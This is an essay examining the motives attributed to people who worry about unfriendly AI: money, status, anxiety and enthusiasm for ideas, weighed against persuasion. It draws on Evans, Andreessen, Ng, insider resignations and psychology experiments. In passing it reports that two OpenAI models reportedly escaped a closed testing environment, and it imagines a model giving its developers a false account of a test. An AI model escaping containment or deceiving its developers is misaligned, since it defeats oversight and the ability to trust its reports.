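# Why people worry about unfriendly AI: anxiety and love of new ideas as rivals to money and status

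## The dispute over why people worry about unfriendly AI

Unfriendly AI is an older name for an artificial intelligence that is far more capable than people and has goals that conflict with human welfare. Until about 2015 it was the usual phrase among the philosophers, programmers and writers who thought such a system might wipe out humanity. People in the field now mostly speak of misaligned superintelligence or existential risk from AI. Some critics dispute the reasoning behind the worry. Others ask what motivates the people who worry, and their answers include money, vanity, anxiety and a fondness for striking ideas.

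An AI can be unfriendly without malice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known of the early worriers, called the problem critical because a general AI is not automatically nice, by default does things that people regard as harmful, and will have ways to gain great intelligence and power. A sceptical writer at Econlib (2016), who reprinted that summary to dispute it, found "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no species is automatically nice, humanity included. This objection addresses Yudkowsky's reasoning, not his character. Newer terms describe the problem as a gap between what builders want and what they get. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, for instance, reports on a survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. One of its two questions concerned AI systems that do not do what the people deploying them intended.

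### Evans's charge

Dylan Evans (2015), in *The Great AI Swindle*, criticized the worriers themselves. Evans, a writer and head of the company Projection Point, wrote the essay for the website Edge, which had asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. He accepted that superintelligent machines pose some danger, but argued that other risks this century are more pressing and more probable, and that the concerned (those who think advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe) answer this with a bad argument. He says they reply that the other risks already receive plenty of discussion, and that even a very low probability of extinction justifies putting some brainpower into preventing it.

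Evans compared that argument to a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger asks a man for his wallet and promises to repay its value many times over. However little the man trusts him, the mugger can promise a reward so large that, even multiplied by its tiny probability, it exceeds the wallet's value. Anyone who always chooses the option with the highest expected value (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability) must therefore hand over the wallet, which nearly everyone finds absurd.

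Evans argued that people who worry about unfriendly AI do the same calculation with human extinction, and that they can get any result they like by counting billions of imaginary future people, perhaps existing only in software, who live for billions of years.

Evans thought that clever people fall for the argument because it panders to their narcissism, since it must be very rewarding to see oneself as one of a few far-sighted thinkers who might save mankind. He also thought that money was a motive. By his account, some of the concerned had persuaded very wealthy donors that the risk is real and that they themselves were best placed to reduce it, and the resulting organisations were diverting philanthropy from more deserving causes. Evans did not name the organisations. An AI researcher quoted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists four bodies then considering the problem: Oxford's Future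 of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Berkeley's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Future of Life Institute at Harvard and MIT. Evans noted that GiveWell, a non-profit that evaluates the cost-effectiveness of charities, refused to endorse any of these "self-proclaimed guardians of the galaxy". He ended by asking "Cui bono?", Latin for "who benefits?", and advised readers to beware less of thinking machines than of their self-appointed masters.

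### Whether the worry is a mugging

Evans's inquiry into motives depends on whether the argument for worrying is like the mugging. If it is a transparent trick, we need some special explanation of why it persuades intelligent people, but there is much less to explain if it is a respectable argument, even a mistaken one. Whether the comparison fits depends partly on the numbers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, wrote the version that Evans retells, as a dialogue. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magical powers, and will use them as promised, at one in 10 quadrillion. He values the contents of his wallet at one happy day of life. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, so the sum runs:

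expected gain = (1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and gives up the wallet.

Bostrom credits the name "Pascal's mugging" to Yudkowsky. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens that, if refused, he will simulate and kill a number of people far too large to write out. A short sentence can name an enormous number, so the stakes in such a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky had no solution and asked philosophers for one. He also wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay. Evans stressed that the people worried about AI had discovered this fallacy themselves, but this helps his argument less than he supposed. Yudkowsky might still have made the error in his work on AI after recognising it in the mugging case, though it is harder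 to believe that he simply failed to see it.

Experts' estimates of the danger are far higher than the mugger's odds of one in 10 quadrillion. Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people with some claim to expertise between 2012 and 2014. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, those in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at around 20 per cent, and those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7 per cent, which is 700 trillion times the mugger's odds. These figures are guesses, and perhaps slanted ones. When a later survey of 2,778 AI researchers produced headlines about a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. But even if the 5 per cent is a thousand times too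 high, the corrected figure of one in 20,000 is still 500 billion times the mugger's odds.

Evans hinted at a stronger argument when he wrote of a small chance of unfriendly AI "or a small chance of preventing it". A 5 per cent chance of catastrophe is compatible with a minute chance that any one donor's money averts it. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a later dialogue on Bostrom's model, builds a mugging from plausible facts about the long-term future and a realistic but infinitesimal likelihood that an everyday act will change it. A gift to an AI safety institute in 2015 may have had odds of that sort, but Evans gave no argument that it did. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post of September 2015, includes a complaint that people had begun to use "Pascal's mugging" loosely, for any argument that combines low probability with huge stakes.

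### The reply on LessWrong

In January 2015 readers discussed the essay on LessWrong, a site where many people worried about AI wrote. One commenter objected that Evans gave no support for two controversial claims. The first was the comparison to a mugging. The commenter suggested that insurance would fit equally well, since people regularly pay a modest but annoying sum for protection against unlikely disasters. The second concerned income. Very few people were making good money from the argument, the commenter said, and most of those few could have got richer faster by more normal means. Someone who had written a book on the singularity (the supposed point at which machine intelligence takes off beyond human reach) reported earning less than the minimum wage for it. This testimony comes from people defending their own circle and should count for little by itself. The reply about GiveWell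 is stronger. GiveWell recommends extremely few charities, and it doesn't endorse the Red Cross or the Salvation Army either.

In the most interesting reply, a commenter argued that looking for motives was a bad line of thought even before anyone mentioned money, and gave three reasons.

People often get things wrong without having bad motives. Evans could be right that people who worry about unfriendly AI have miscalculated and still have no grounds for calling them narcissists. He seems to look for a motive because they are clever, as though clever people needed a special reason to be wrong. But a long chain of speculative reasoning about a technology that does not exist gives even clever people many chances to make mistakes.

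The commenter next argued that accusers who find a view obviously correct can very easily conclude that those who reject it are getting it wrong on purpose. People worried about AI can just as easily conclude this about the sceptics, who think an AI catastrophe very unlikely. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist convinced of the danger, attributes part of the doubt to the doubters' interests. He argues that researchers and executives whose careers, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed development will find it difficult to accept that their product may be unsafe. He also cites Baum's suggestion that machines able to outperform people threaten their sense of self-worth, so some people may reject the prospect even if it is real. Each camp can thus explain the other's opinion as comfortable or profitable. Someone in the LessWrong thread made the point by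 asking another member, "how sure are you of your motivations?"

Finally, even if hidden motives are at work, an observer may pick the wrong ones. The commenter wrote that concern about unfriendly AI might come more from anxiety, or from "ooh, shiny! cool idea!", than from narcissism or money. This was an aside with no evidence behind it, but the essay does have a gap here. Evans reasons that there must be a motive, then considers only two, both discreditable.

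Critics of people who worry about unfriendly AI also disagree about what motivates them. Among the insults that Yampolskiy collected, "paranoid", "AI anxiety" and "technopanic" suggest fear, while "megalomaniacal" suggests vanity. Another, "fear of technology, opportunism, or ignorance", covers fear, gain and honest error. That phrase leaves out delight in the ideas, though outsiders have felt it. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes some of his cleverest arguments, including the mugging dialogue, as simple, toylike and "a pleasure to consider".

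### What a motive could explain, and in whom

Evans offers a motive explanation, which explains why someone holds a belief by citing what the belief does for them rather than the evidence for it. Such explanations usually rely on motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants for other reasons. Someone who reasons this way isn't necessarily lying, and the conclusion may still be true.

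"Why do they worry?" combines several questions, and a motive that helps explain one may not help explain another. One question is why a person first takes an interest in unfriendly AI, when most people have never thought much about it. Curiosity about a strange idea is a more likely reason than a salary, since few people are paid to work on a subject before they have looked into it. Another question is why the person comes to assign a particular probability to a catastrophe.

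Evans mainly disputes the further step of ranking the danger above others. A person might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent and still think that pandemics deserve the next million dollars. Participants in the LessWrong thread defended a high ranking on grounds unrelated to motive. One argued that AI is a serious problem even if it makes up only 5 or 10 per cent of the coming century's existential risk, and that donors had neglected it even more than the other risks. Another argued that a society that solves climate change must still face engineered diseases, whereas one that gets superintelligence right has the means to solve everything else. Someone in the thread objected that this argument assumes AI takes off fairly fast, and will not persuade anyone who thinks an AI is unlikely to improve itself repeatedly.

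The last thing to explain is why people voice the worry in public, whether by writing a book, signing a letter or asking for a grant. Income and reputation affect this most directly, because they depend on what a person says rather than what the person privately thinks. Evans does not separate the reasons for speaking from the reasons for believing. He says narcissism leads people to fall for the argument and income benefits those who advance it, then treats both as reasons to distrust the worry as a whole. But a campaigner can take money to promote a belief she formed years before anyone paid her, and an engineer can hold the same belief and keep quiet because voicing it would harm his career.

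The explanation also depends on who is worried. Evans had in mind specialists and campaigners, meaning the researchers, writers and institute staff who argue that unfriendly AI is a danger and sometimes earn their living by doing so. The incentives of AI company employees are less clear. On Yampolskiy's account, their pay should push them towards complacency, but later critics charged that alarm profits the companies. Members of the public get no grants and little admiration for worrying. If many of them worry too, neither money nor status can explain it directly, although specialists with motives of their own may have persuaded them.

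There are therefore five competing explanations: money, status (including the flattering self-image that Evans calls narcissism), anxiety, enthusiasm for bold ideas, and persuasion by argument and events. Persuasion is the only one that is not a motive. It covers people who were taken in by a bad argument as well as people who followed a good one, so it is compatible with the commenter's remark that people often err without any motive. Several of the five explanations can apply to one person. A student may take up the subject because it is strange and exciting, come to believe in the danger because she cannot find the flaw in the argument, lose sleep over it for a year, and end up speaking at conferences partly because that is now her job.

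## The case for money and status, and what insiders' conduct shows

Critics have described three ways to make money from worry about AI. A charity can use it to raise donations, and a company can use it to win laws that burden competitors or to make its own product sound powerful. These would reward different people in different years, so a donation to an Oxford institute in 2012 does not explain why an engineer at OpenAI was worried in 2026.

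### Donations to small institutes

Around 2010, online critics of the Singularity Institute, the small non-profit where Yudkowsky worked, pointed out that it cited the danger from AI when asking for funds. They suggested that its staff were spreading fear to bring in money, and Evans later made the same charge against a wider group of organisations. The critics were right that such organisations depend on warnings of danger for their funding, because nobody can raise money to prevent a catastrophe without telling donors that one is possible.

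Donations explain much less about belief. One of those early critics admitted that people who sincerely believe in a large risk will want to work on it, and that the leaders of any group they join will then benefit from its funding. So worried people would end up paid by donors whether the belief or the salary came first.

Donations do affect who we hear from. Donors who fear AI will pay researchers who share that fear, not ones who think the subject is silly. Full-time specialists will then be more worried, on average, than the other people who could have had their jobs, even if none of them has changed their beliefs for a salary. This is a good reason to give less weight to the number of specialists who are worried, but it doesn't show that any one of them is insincere.

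### Laws that burden competitors

By 2023 companies were selling AI systems to the public, and critics turned from charities to firms. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed from economists a comparison with Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society. Bootleggers, who sold illegal liquor, gained from it because it closed down their legal competitors. In Andreessen's comparison, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI threatens humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved firms from start-ups and open-source rivals.

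Andreessen thinks the bootleggers win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers wanted in order to break up the "too big to fail" banks. He says the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger.

This theory explains how laws pass, but it does little to explain why anyone believes AI is dangerous. Andreessen concedes that the Baptists would pass a lie-detector test. If he is right, most people who worry about AI are sincere, and some executives exploit them. To accuse the worried people themselves of self-interest, he argues that anyone who receives a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed the link offered as an example of universities paying people to attack AI. He found a project by researchers already employed at Stanford, who had reported many benefits of AI along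 with some causes for concern. In any case, being paid doesn't show that someone is a bootlegger, since sincere believers such as Baptist ministers also receive salaries.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI through his company DeepLearning.AI, gave a longer list of incentives in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in the 30 October 2024 issue of the company's newsletter, The Batch. He wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors, including those who release open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. He also mentioned people who hope to sell help in complying with new rules, and he alleged that a prominent backer of a California bill, SB 1047, had an undisclosed interest of this kind. The bill, which the governor vetoed, would have made developers of very large models, such as those costing $100 million to train, liable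 for unintended harms, according to an article in the same issue (2024).

A year later a White House official made the accusation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay in which he called himself "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Regulatory capture means that a company shapes the rules it must follow to its own advantage. Sacks said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

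Anthropic's chief executive replied a week later without naming Sacks. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) defended the company's support for SB 53, a California bill that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts any company with annual gross revenue below $500 million. He wrote that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell its services to companies under Chinese control.

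The exemption is a good answer to Sacks, since a start-up below the threshold has nothing to comply with. It is a weaker answer to Ng, because some developers of open-weights models are very large companies. Amodei also says that Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption, so a regulated company helped shape its own regulation, which is at least how capture begins. A duty to publish safety protocols is also least burdensome for a company that already publishes them, as Anthropic did. Anthropic did lose sales in China, but in the same passage Amodei argues for keeping American chips out of Chinese data centres, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

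Anthropic could have supported SB 53 because it sincerely feared AI or because it wanted to hold back its rivals. To tell which, we would need a restriction that Anthropic accepted even though it hurt Anthropic more than its competitors. Its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies comes closest, because Amodei says no other frontier company had done the same. The refusal is some evidence against a purely commercial motive, but it relies on Amodei's own account and has more to do with national rivalry than with unfriendly AI.

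### Danger as an advertisement

Ng also claims in his letter that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors, who reason that anything able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. That would explain why some AI companies warn the public that their own product might kill everyone, which companies rarely do.

However, people can promote AI's power without warning of extinction, as Andreessen does in his essay. He calls AI possibly the most important and best thing civilisation has ever created, and he dismisses as a superstition the idea that it will decide to kill us. An executive who wanted only to impress investors could say the same without inviting regulation. Amodei also had revenue growth to show them. In his reply to the critics, he reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months.

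The suspicion was still common enough in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, denied it in his announcement. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." In the same thread, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reproduced at length in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press to sound reasonable, and voice their fears in private.

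If Coxon is right, insiders express more alarm in private than in public, which is the opposite of how advertisers behave. We have mainly his word for it, but some former colleagues supported him. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there that works on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. He also said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Few customers would find this reassuring, and a publicist would surely have cut the part about the plan, though a cynic could reply that it still presents the company as on its way to superintelligence.

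Warnings may impress investors whether or not anyone intends them to. Even if a frightening interview raised a company's valuation, the speaker might still have believed what they said.

### The sceptics' own interests

The three accusers also had money or a career at stake in AI. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the industry, describes the firm as one of the biggest boosters of cryptocurrency, and presents his enthusiasm for AI as a new story to fill the gap after that market collapsed. Sacks came to government from venture capital. Ng's company sells AI training, and demand for it depends on how many people want to enter the field. In an earlier letter, The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, Ng complained that talk of extinction was scaring young people away from AI. He opened his Halloween letter in The Batch (2025)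 by launching a paid membership for learning AI skills.

None of this makes Ng insincere, any more than a grant makes a safety researcher insincere. People tend to choose work that fits their beliefs, so those who think AI is mostly beneficial tend to build businesses on it, and those who think it is dangerous tend to work at safety institutes. Ng is also the fairest of the three. He wrote that it is hard to guess the motives behind any one person's actions, and that he would usually rather argue about policies on their merits. He encouraged people to declare their motives and, in declaring his own, said he strongly supported the AI community and open source. He did not mention the courses, but readers of a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI almost certainly knew about them.

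If Yampolskiy is right, owning shares in an AI company gives an employee a reason to play down the danger, but on the advertising theory it gives the same employee a reason to exaggerate it. Anyone who chooses between these theories after hearing the employee's opinion can attribute any opinion to money. The incentive is a useful explanation only if we can say beforehand which opinion it encourages, and nobody has done that convincingly for the staff of AI companies.

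### The reward for giving a warning

Admiration might motivate people who make no money from worrying about AI. Critics have in mind both esteem from other people and the private satisfaction of seeing oneself as a rescuer, and each needs separate evidence. Evans's main charge was the second.

Andreessen thinks the idea explains why some people who call AI an existential danger keep building and funding it. He recalls that Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, spoke of his guilt, and that the mathematician John von Neumann remarked, "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." A scientist who says that his work may end the world also says that it is extremely important, without sounding boastful.

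Ng describes a slower process. He says he has seen people begin with mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive attention or praise for them, and become more alarmist over time. Some, he says, then feel obliged to stay consistent with their earlier statements. This is one person's observation, and he gives no examples. I still find it the most believable form of the status explanation, because it doesn't require anyone to lie or be especially vain.

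The process depends on warnings earning esteem, and Boyer and Parren (2015) tested something close to this in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*. To explain why rumours and legends are so full of danger, they proposed that people judge someone who passes on a warning to be more competent than someone who does not, and so take the message more seriously.

They wrote pairs of short texts about ordinary products, supposedly by two different people. The texts in each pair gave the same information in slightly different words, except for one sentence. In a description of a trek through the Amazon, one author warned of leeches that can cause serious burns, while the other mentioned colourful birds and flowers. American participants recruited online read both texts side by side and said which author seemed more competent, or answered "don't know". The researchers left out anyone who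 finished in under two minutes, which was too fast to have read everything. That removed a third of the 166 people in the first study and about a quarter of those in the next two.

In the first study, one author warned of a threat and the other said something neutral. Boyer and Parren then asked whether any bad news would have the same effect as a threat, so in the second and third studies the other author said something negative but less dangerous, such as that the Amazon is the poorest region of Brazil.

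| Study and people counted | Text | Chose the author who warned | Chose the other author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: warning against neutral fact (111) | Amazon trek | 73.0% | 21.6% |
| | Installing a program | 68.5% | 26.1% |
| | Cooking a stew | 55.9% | 40.5% |
| 2: warning against negative fact (129) | Amazon trek | 71.3% | 24.8% |
| | Installing a program | 72.9% | 24.0% |
| | Cooking a stew | 60.5% | 34.9% |
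| 3: warning against negative fact (128) | Seaside resort | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| | Babies' nappies | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| | Washing machine | 66.9% | 33.1% |

The researchers compared the results of the first two studies with one third, the share each answer would get if people picked at random from three. Hardly anyone chose "don't know", so one half is a fairer comparison. By that standard, chance could easily explain the result for the stew in the first study, about 62 people against 45, but not the results for the trek and the program.

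The warning made no clear difference for the resort or the nappies, as Boyer and Parren had predicted. In an earlier test of the sentences, 55 other people saw nearly as much danger in the "negative" sentences for these two products as in the warnings. The person who gave the warning therefore didn't stand out as the one who mentioned a danger, so the result fits the theory.

The fourth study matters most for the argument about AI. In it, 69 people read the texts one after the other and rated how useful each was on a scale of 1 to 7. Among the texts people read first, those with a warning scored 5.4 and those without scored 5.5. An author who gave a warning gained nothing until readers could compare the text with one that had no warning. In a fifth study, 68 people again judged the author who gave a warning to be more competent, but also less pleasant, and they saw little difference in honesty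 over all three texts.

So people who warn of a danger can seem more competent, though somewhat less likeable, when the audience can compare them with someone who left the danger out. This partly resembles a debate between a concerned expert and one who talks only about the benefits of AI, but most sceptics argue that the danger is unreal, and the writers in these experiments never contradicted each other. Boyer and Parren also deliberately used only plausible warnings, because they expected many participants to reject outlandish ones. They suggest that the effect could be as strong or stronger for graver threats, provided the audience believes them. For most of the period since 2010, a person warning about superintelligence could not rely on being believed, and an academic who took up the subject early risked looking foolish.

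The participants were also only listeners. The experiments show that a reward exists, but not that speakers want it or adjust their beliefs to get it. A person who warns of a real leech earns the same credit. Experiments on listeners can't detect the private pleasure of feeling like a rescuer, which needs no audience.

### What insiders gave up

When money and belief conflict, people's conduct is better evidence of their motives than their incentives are. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI until April 2024. When he left, the company wanted him to sign a promise not to disparage it, and he understood that he could lose his vested equity, the shares he had already earned through his time there, if he refused. He estimated that these shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He refused to sign. After press reports the following month, OpenAI dropped the condition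 and said it would not take vested equity from former staff.

Kokotajlo's refusal is just as informative despite OpenAI's retreat, because he expected to lose the shares when he made the decision. A man who chiefly wanted money would have signed. The refusal is weaker evidence against status as a motive. He gave up the shares for the right to criticise the company in public, and he later became one of the best-known forecasters of AI catastrophe. Someone who wanted a reputation might have done the same, although it would have been a very expensive gamble.

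Far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, and they gave up far less by doing so. Lichtenberg reports that more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed it after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment. They asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" the development of AI. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and both companies endorsed the letter.

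An employee risked little by signing a letter that the founders had signed too, and gained little glory as one name among more than a thousand. Status within the company may have mattered more, since abstaining could be awkward at a firm where most colleagues are worried. The financial motive is also unclear. Many signers presumably held shares that slower development could make less valuable, but Andreessen could answer that a government-set pace favors the leading companies, and that the signers were asking for tools that might never be used. The letter is good evidence that concern had spread well beyond people who live on donations, though it would be unwise to infer much from it about anyone's motives.

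The timing of Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 makes it more informative. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that shares there vest after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said. Someone with the same opinions and an ordinary interest in money would have waited two months before posting the same thread. According to the Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he said the financial cost barely entered into his decision.

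Coxon had no financial interest in Anthropic, but he still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He stood to gain from alarm if it makes AI companies look valuable, as the advertising theory holds, but to lose if it brings regulation. Coxon's sacrifice was real, though Mills gives no value for the equity he lost, and a researcher with three years' experience at the two companies could probably find well-paid work elsewhere.

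Coxon did become famous. His announcement drew more than 100 million views within days, and interviews followed. But fame could have motivated him only if he expected it, and Lichtenberg's figures for earlier resignations suggest how much attention Coxon could have expected. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew about a million in two days. Lichtenberg attributes Coxon's much larger audience mostly to timing, as the American public had since turned against data centres. Coxon could not have counted on that, but even a million views would be plenty for a 27-year-old researcher little known outside the industry.

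A sacrifice also makes the person who warns more admirable, so even if it counts against greed, it might be motivated by a desire for admiration. Coxon's case gives this suspicion little support, because his thread had already spread widely when he told Mills about the shares. Someone who wanted credit for the sacrifice would probably have mentioned it at the start.

Two striking cases don't show what motivates everyone who worries. Journalists write about the people who leave, especially those who lose money by it. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Their resignations are therefore much weaker evidence about the role of money. Most worried employees have not resigned, and Andreessen advised watching what such people do and ignoring what they say.

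Coxon had an explanation for why people stay. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not deeply taken in the risk, while those at Anthropic understand it well but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. That conclusion is very convenient for anyone with a salary and unvested shares, and motivated reasoning may well have helped some of them reach it. Money would then explain why they keep building, but not why they are afraid, since an employee who wanted only to keep the job with an easy conscience would do better to believe the danger was small.

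Coxon had chosen Anthropic for its reputation for putting safety first. A week before he resigned, he tried to stay by moving from training models to research on making them safer, but he said the change was not enough to lift a persistent "feeling of impending doom".

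## The case for anxiety

Coxon's feeling of doom might follow from his forecast, since anyone who expects AI to kill everyone within a few years has good reason to feel terrible. People who explain the worry by anxiety think the person was already uneasy before coming across the idea of unfriendly AI, and that the unease makes the idea seem more probable than the evidence alone would.

Anxiety could make people worry about unfriendly AI by distorting their judgement, as tiredness does. That would not strictly be a motive, because they gain nothing from the mistake. But the belief could also serve a purpose by giving someone who already feels dread a respectable reason for it. Psychologists have mainly run experiments on the distortion. The claim that the belief serves a purpose comes mostly from people describing themselves and their friends.

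### From a feeling to a forecast

A programmer who worries easily reads that an AI model gave its developers a false account of what it did during a test. She notices the story and remembers it. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, cite research showing that people notice and remember bad events more readily than good ones, and that anxious people are more inclined to pick up rumours and pass them on. After a year she may know many more alarming stories about AI than a calmer colleague who reads the same newspapers.

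The story is also ambiguous, because the model may have deceived its developers or made an ordinary mistake. The programmer expects harm, so she takes it as a sign of deception, and the next ambiguous story then seems to confirm her interpretation.

Her fear may also come from something unrelated to AI. Americans' emotions about the attacks of 11 September 2001 influenced how likely they thought they were to catch the flu. People reminded of the 2004 Asian tsunami saw their own lives as more limited, with fewer opportunities, than people who weren't reminded. A programmer frightened by a parent's illness might likewise think an AI catastrophe more likely without having learned anything about AI.

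Finally, nobody knows what a superintelligent machine would do. A calm person can accept that the outcome might be good or bad, but an anxious person can react to the uncertainty almost as if the machine were known to be dangerous.

### Fear, anger and risk

The psychologists Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, tested whether fear in particular makes people pessimistic or whether any unpleasant emotion does. They compared fear with anger, which is also unpleasant. A frightened person feels uncertain and powerless, while an angry person feels sure of what has happened and able to act, so Lerner and Keltner expected fearful people to overestimate risks and angry people to underestimate them.

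In their first study, people chose between a programme certain to save some victims of a disease and a gamble that might save all of them or none. Fearful people tended to avoid the gamble and angry people were more willing to take it, whether the question mentioned lives saved or lives lost. In the second, 601 people estimated how likely various events were to happen to them, compared with other people. More fearful people were more pessimistic, while angrier people were more optimistic, much as happy people were. In the third, this difference was greatest when it was unclear how certain or controllable an event was. In the fourth, the researchers induced fear or anger themselves and found the same difference. That study matters most here, because the others can't show whether fear causes pessimism or the reverse.

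In *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments* (2025), Lu, Efendić and Feldman repeated the first three studies with 780 Americans recruited online. They had some doubts about the original work because a few of its results had narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the third study had compared selected groups of high scorers instead of using everyone's scores. In the new sample, the predicted pattern appeared for people's expectations overall, for good events and for ambiguous events, but not for bad events or for the choice between the safe programme and the gamble. Chambers (2024) approved the project for a peer-review platform in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, a title that fairly summarises the results.

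The pattern failed for bad events but held for ambiguous ones, and an AI catastrophe is both. The prediction also covered anger and happiness, so its failure for bad events does not prove that fear made no difference to them. But participants were judging their own lives, not the future of humanity, and Lu and colleagues left out the fourth study, the only one that tested cause and effect. They also measured hope, which is pleasant but, like fear, involves uncertainty and little control. If feeling uncertain and lacking control produce pessimism, hopeful people should have judged ambiguous events as fearful people did, but they did not. This counts against the idea that uncertainty is frightening in itself.

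Some dangers also frighten people more than others that kill as many. In 1987 the psychologist Paul Slovic described two dimensions that help explain why. Dangers rate high on "dread" if they seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and high on "unknown" if they are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Lay people's ratings of risk followed dread closely, while experts' ratings followed the number of deaths per year. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, college students ranked nuclear power the riskiest and experts ranked it twentieth.

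Unfriendly AI would score near the top on both dimensions. Experts also have no annual deaths from it to count, so they may have to rely on impressions, as lay people do. But a danger that is catastrophic and hard to control really is worse than one that is neither, so the scores help explain why people fear AI but don't show that they fear it too much.

Dread of AI should also make people expect less benefit from it. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (2021) reports two studies in which people who judged a technology riskier also tended to judge it less useful, as though both judgments came from a general like or dislike of it. Yet many people who worry about AI expect enormous benefits if it goes well, which would be unlikely if they simply dreaded the technology. One LessWrong participant, for example, thought it could solve every other problem.

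### Why people believe warnings

Boyer and Parren showed that a warning can make the speaker seem competent. Fessler and colleagues asked whether listeners also find warnings easier to believe. They showed 202 American volunteers statements supposedly taken from the news. Ten facts came in two versions, one stressing a danger and the other a benefit. One version might give the percentage of people harmed by some activity, and the other the percentage who enjoyed it unharmed. Each participant saw only one version of each fact and rated its truth from 1 to 7.

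Statements about dangers scored 4.74 on average, and statements about benefits scored 4.34. In a second study of 977 people, the averages were 4.59 and 4.16. The difference is modest but hard to attribute to prior knowledge, because the paired statements reported the same facts. The German researcher Hilbig had already found a similar preference for negative statements. *Electoral fortunes reverse, mindsets do not* (Samore, Fessler and colleagues, 2018) again found that people believed in dangers more readily, in American samples of 449 and 436.

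Fessler and colleagues also asked the 977 people how dangerous they thought the world was. Those who thought it more dangerous were slightly more inclined to believe the warnings, but no more inclined to believe in the benefits. This is similar to the case of the anxious programmer, but the link was tiny (a standardised coefficient of 0.08) and explained less than 1 per cent of the differences in how much people believed the warnings. The researchers also could not rule out that believing warnings makes the world seem more dangerous.

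A small bias might still matter if it acts each time a story passes from one person to the next. When seven students classified 220 popular urban legends, they identified a danger about three times as often as a benefit. Warnings about AI might spread more easily than reassurance for the same reason. But since most people seem to share the bias, it does little to explain why one engineer worries about AI and another does not.

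### The cost of a false alarm

Fessler and colleagues think people evolved to believe warnings because ignoring a true one usually does more harm than heeding a false one. They compare the mind to a smoke detector, which people deliberately make sensitive enough to go off when someone burns toast.

Suppose a needless alarm costs 1, a missed danger costs 99, and *p* is the probability that the danger is real. On average, ignoring the warning costs 99*p*. Heeding it costs 1 − *p*, if the precaution works. Heeding it is therefore cheaper when

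99*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/100

If ignoring a true warning does 99 times as much harm as heeding a false one, it makes sense to act on any warning with more than a 1 per cent chance of being true. If two out of 100 warnings are true, someone who heeds them all suffers 98 units of harm from false alarms, while someone who ignores them all suffers 198 from the two disasters.

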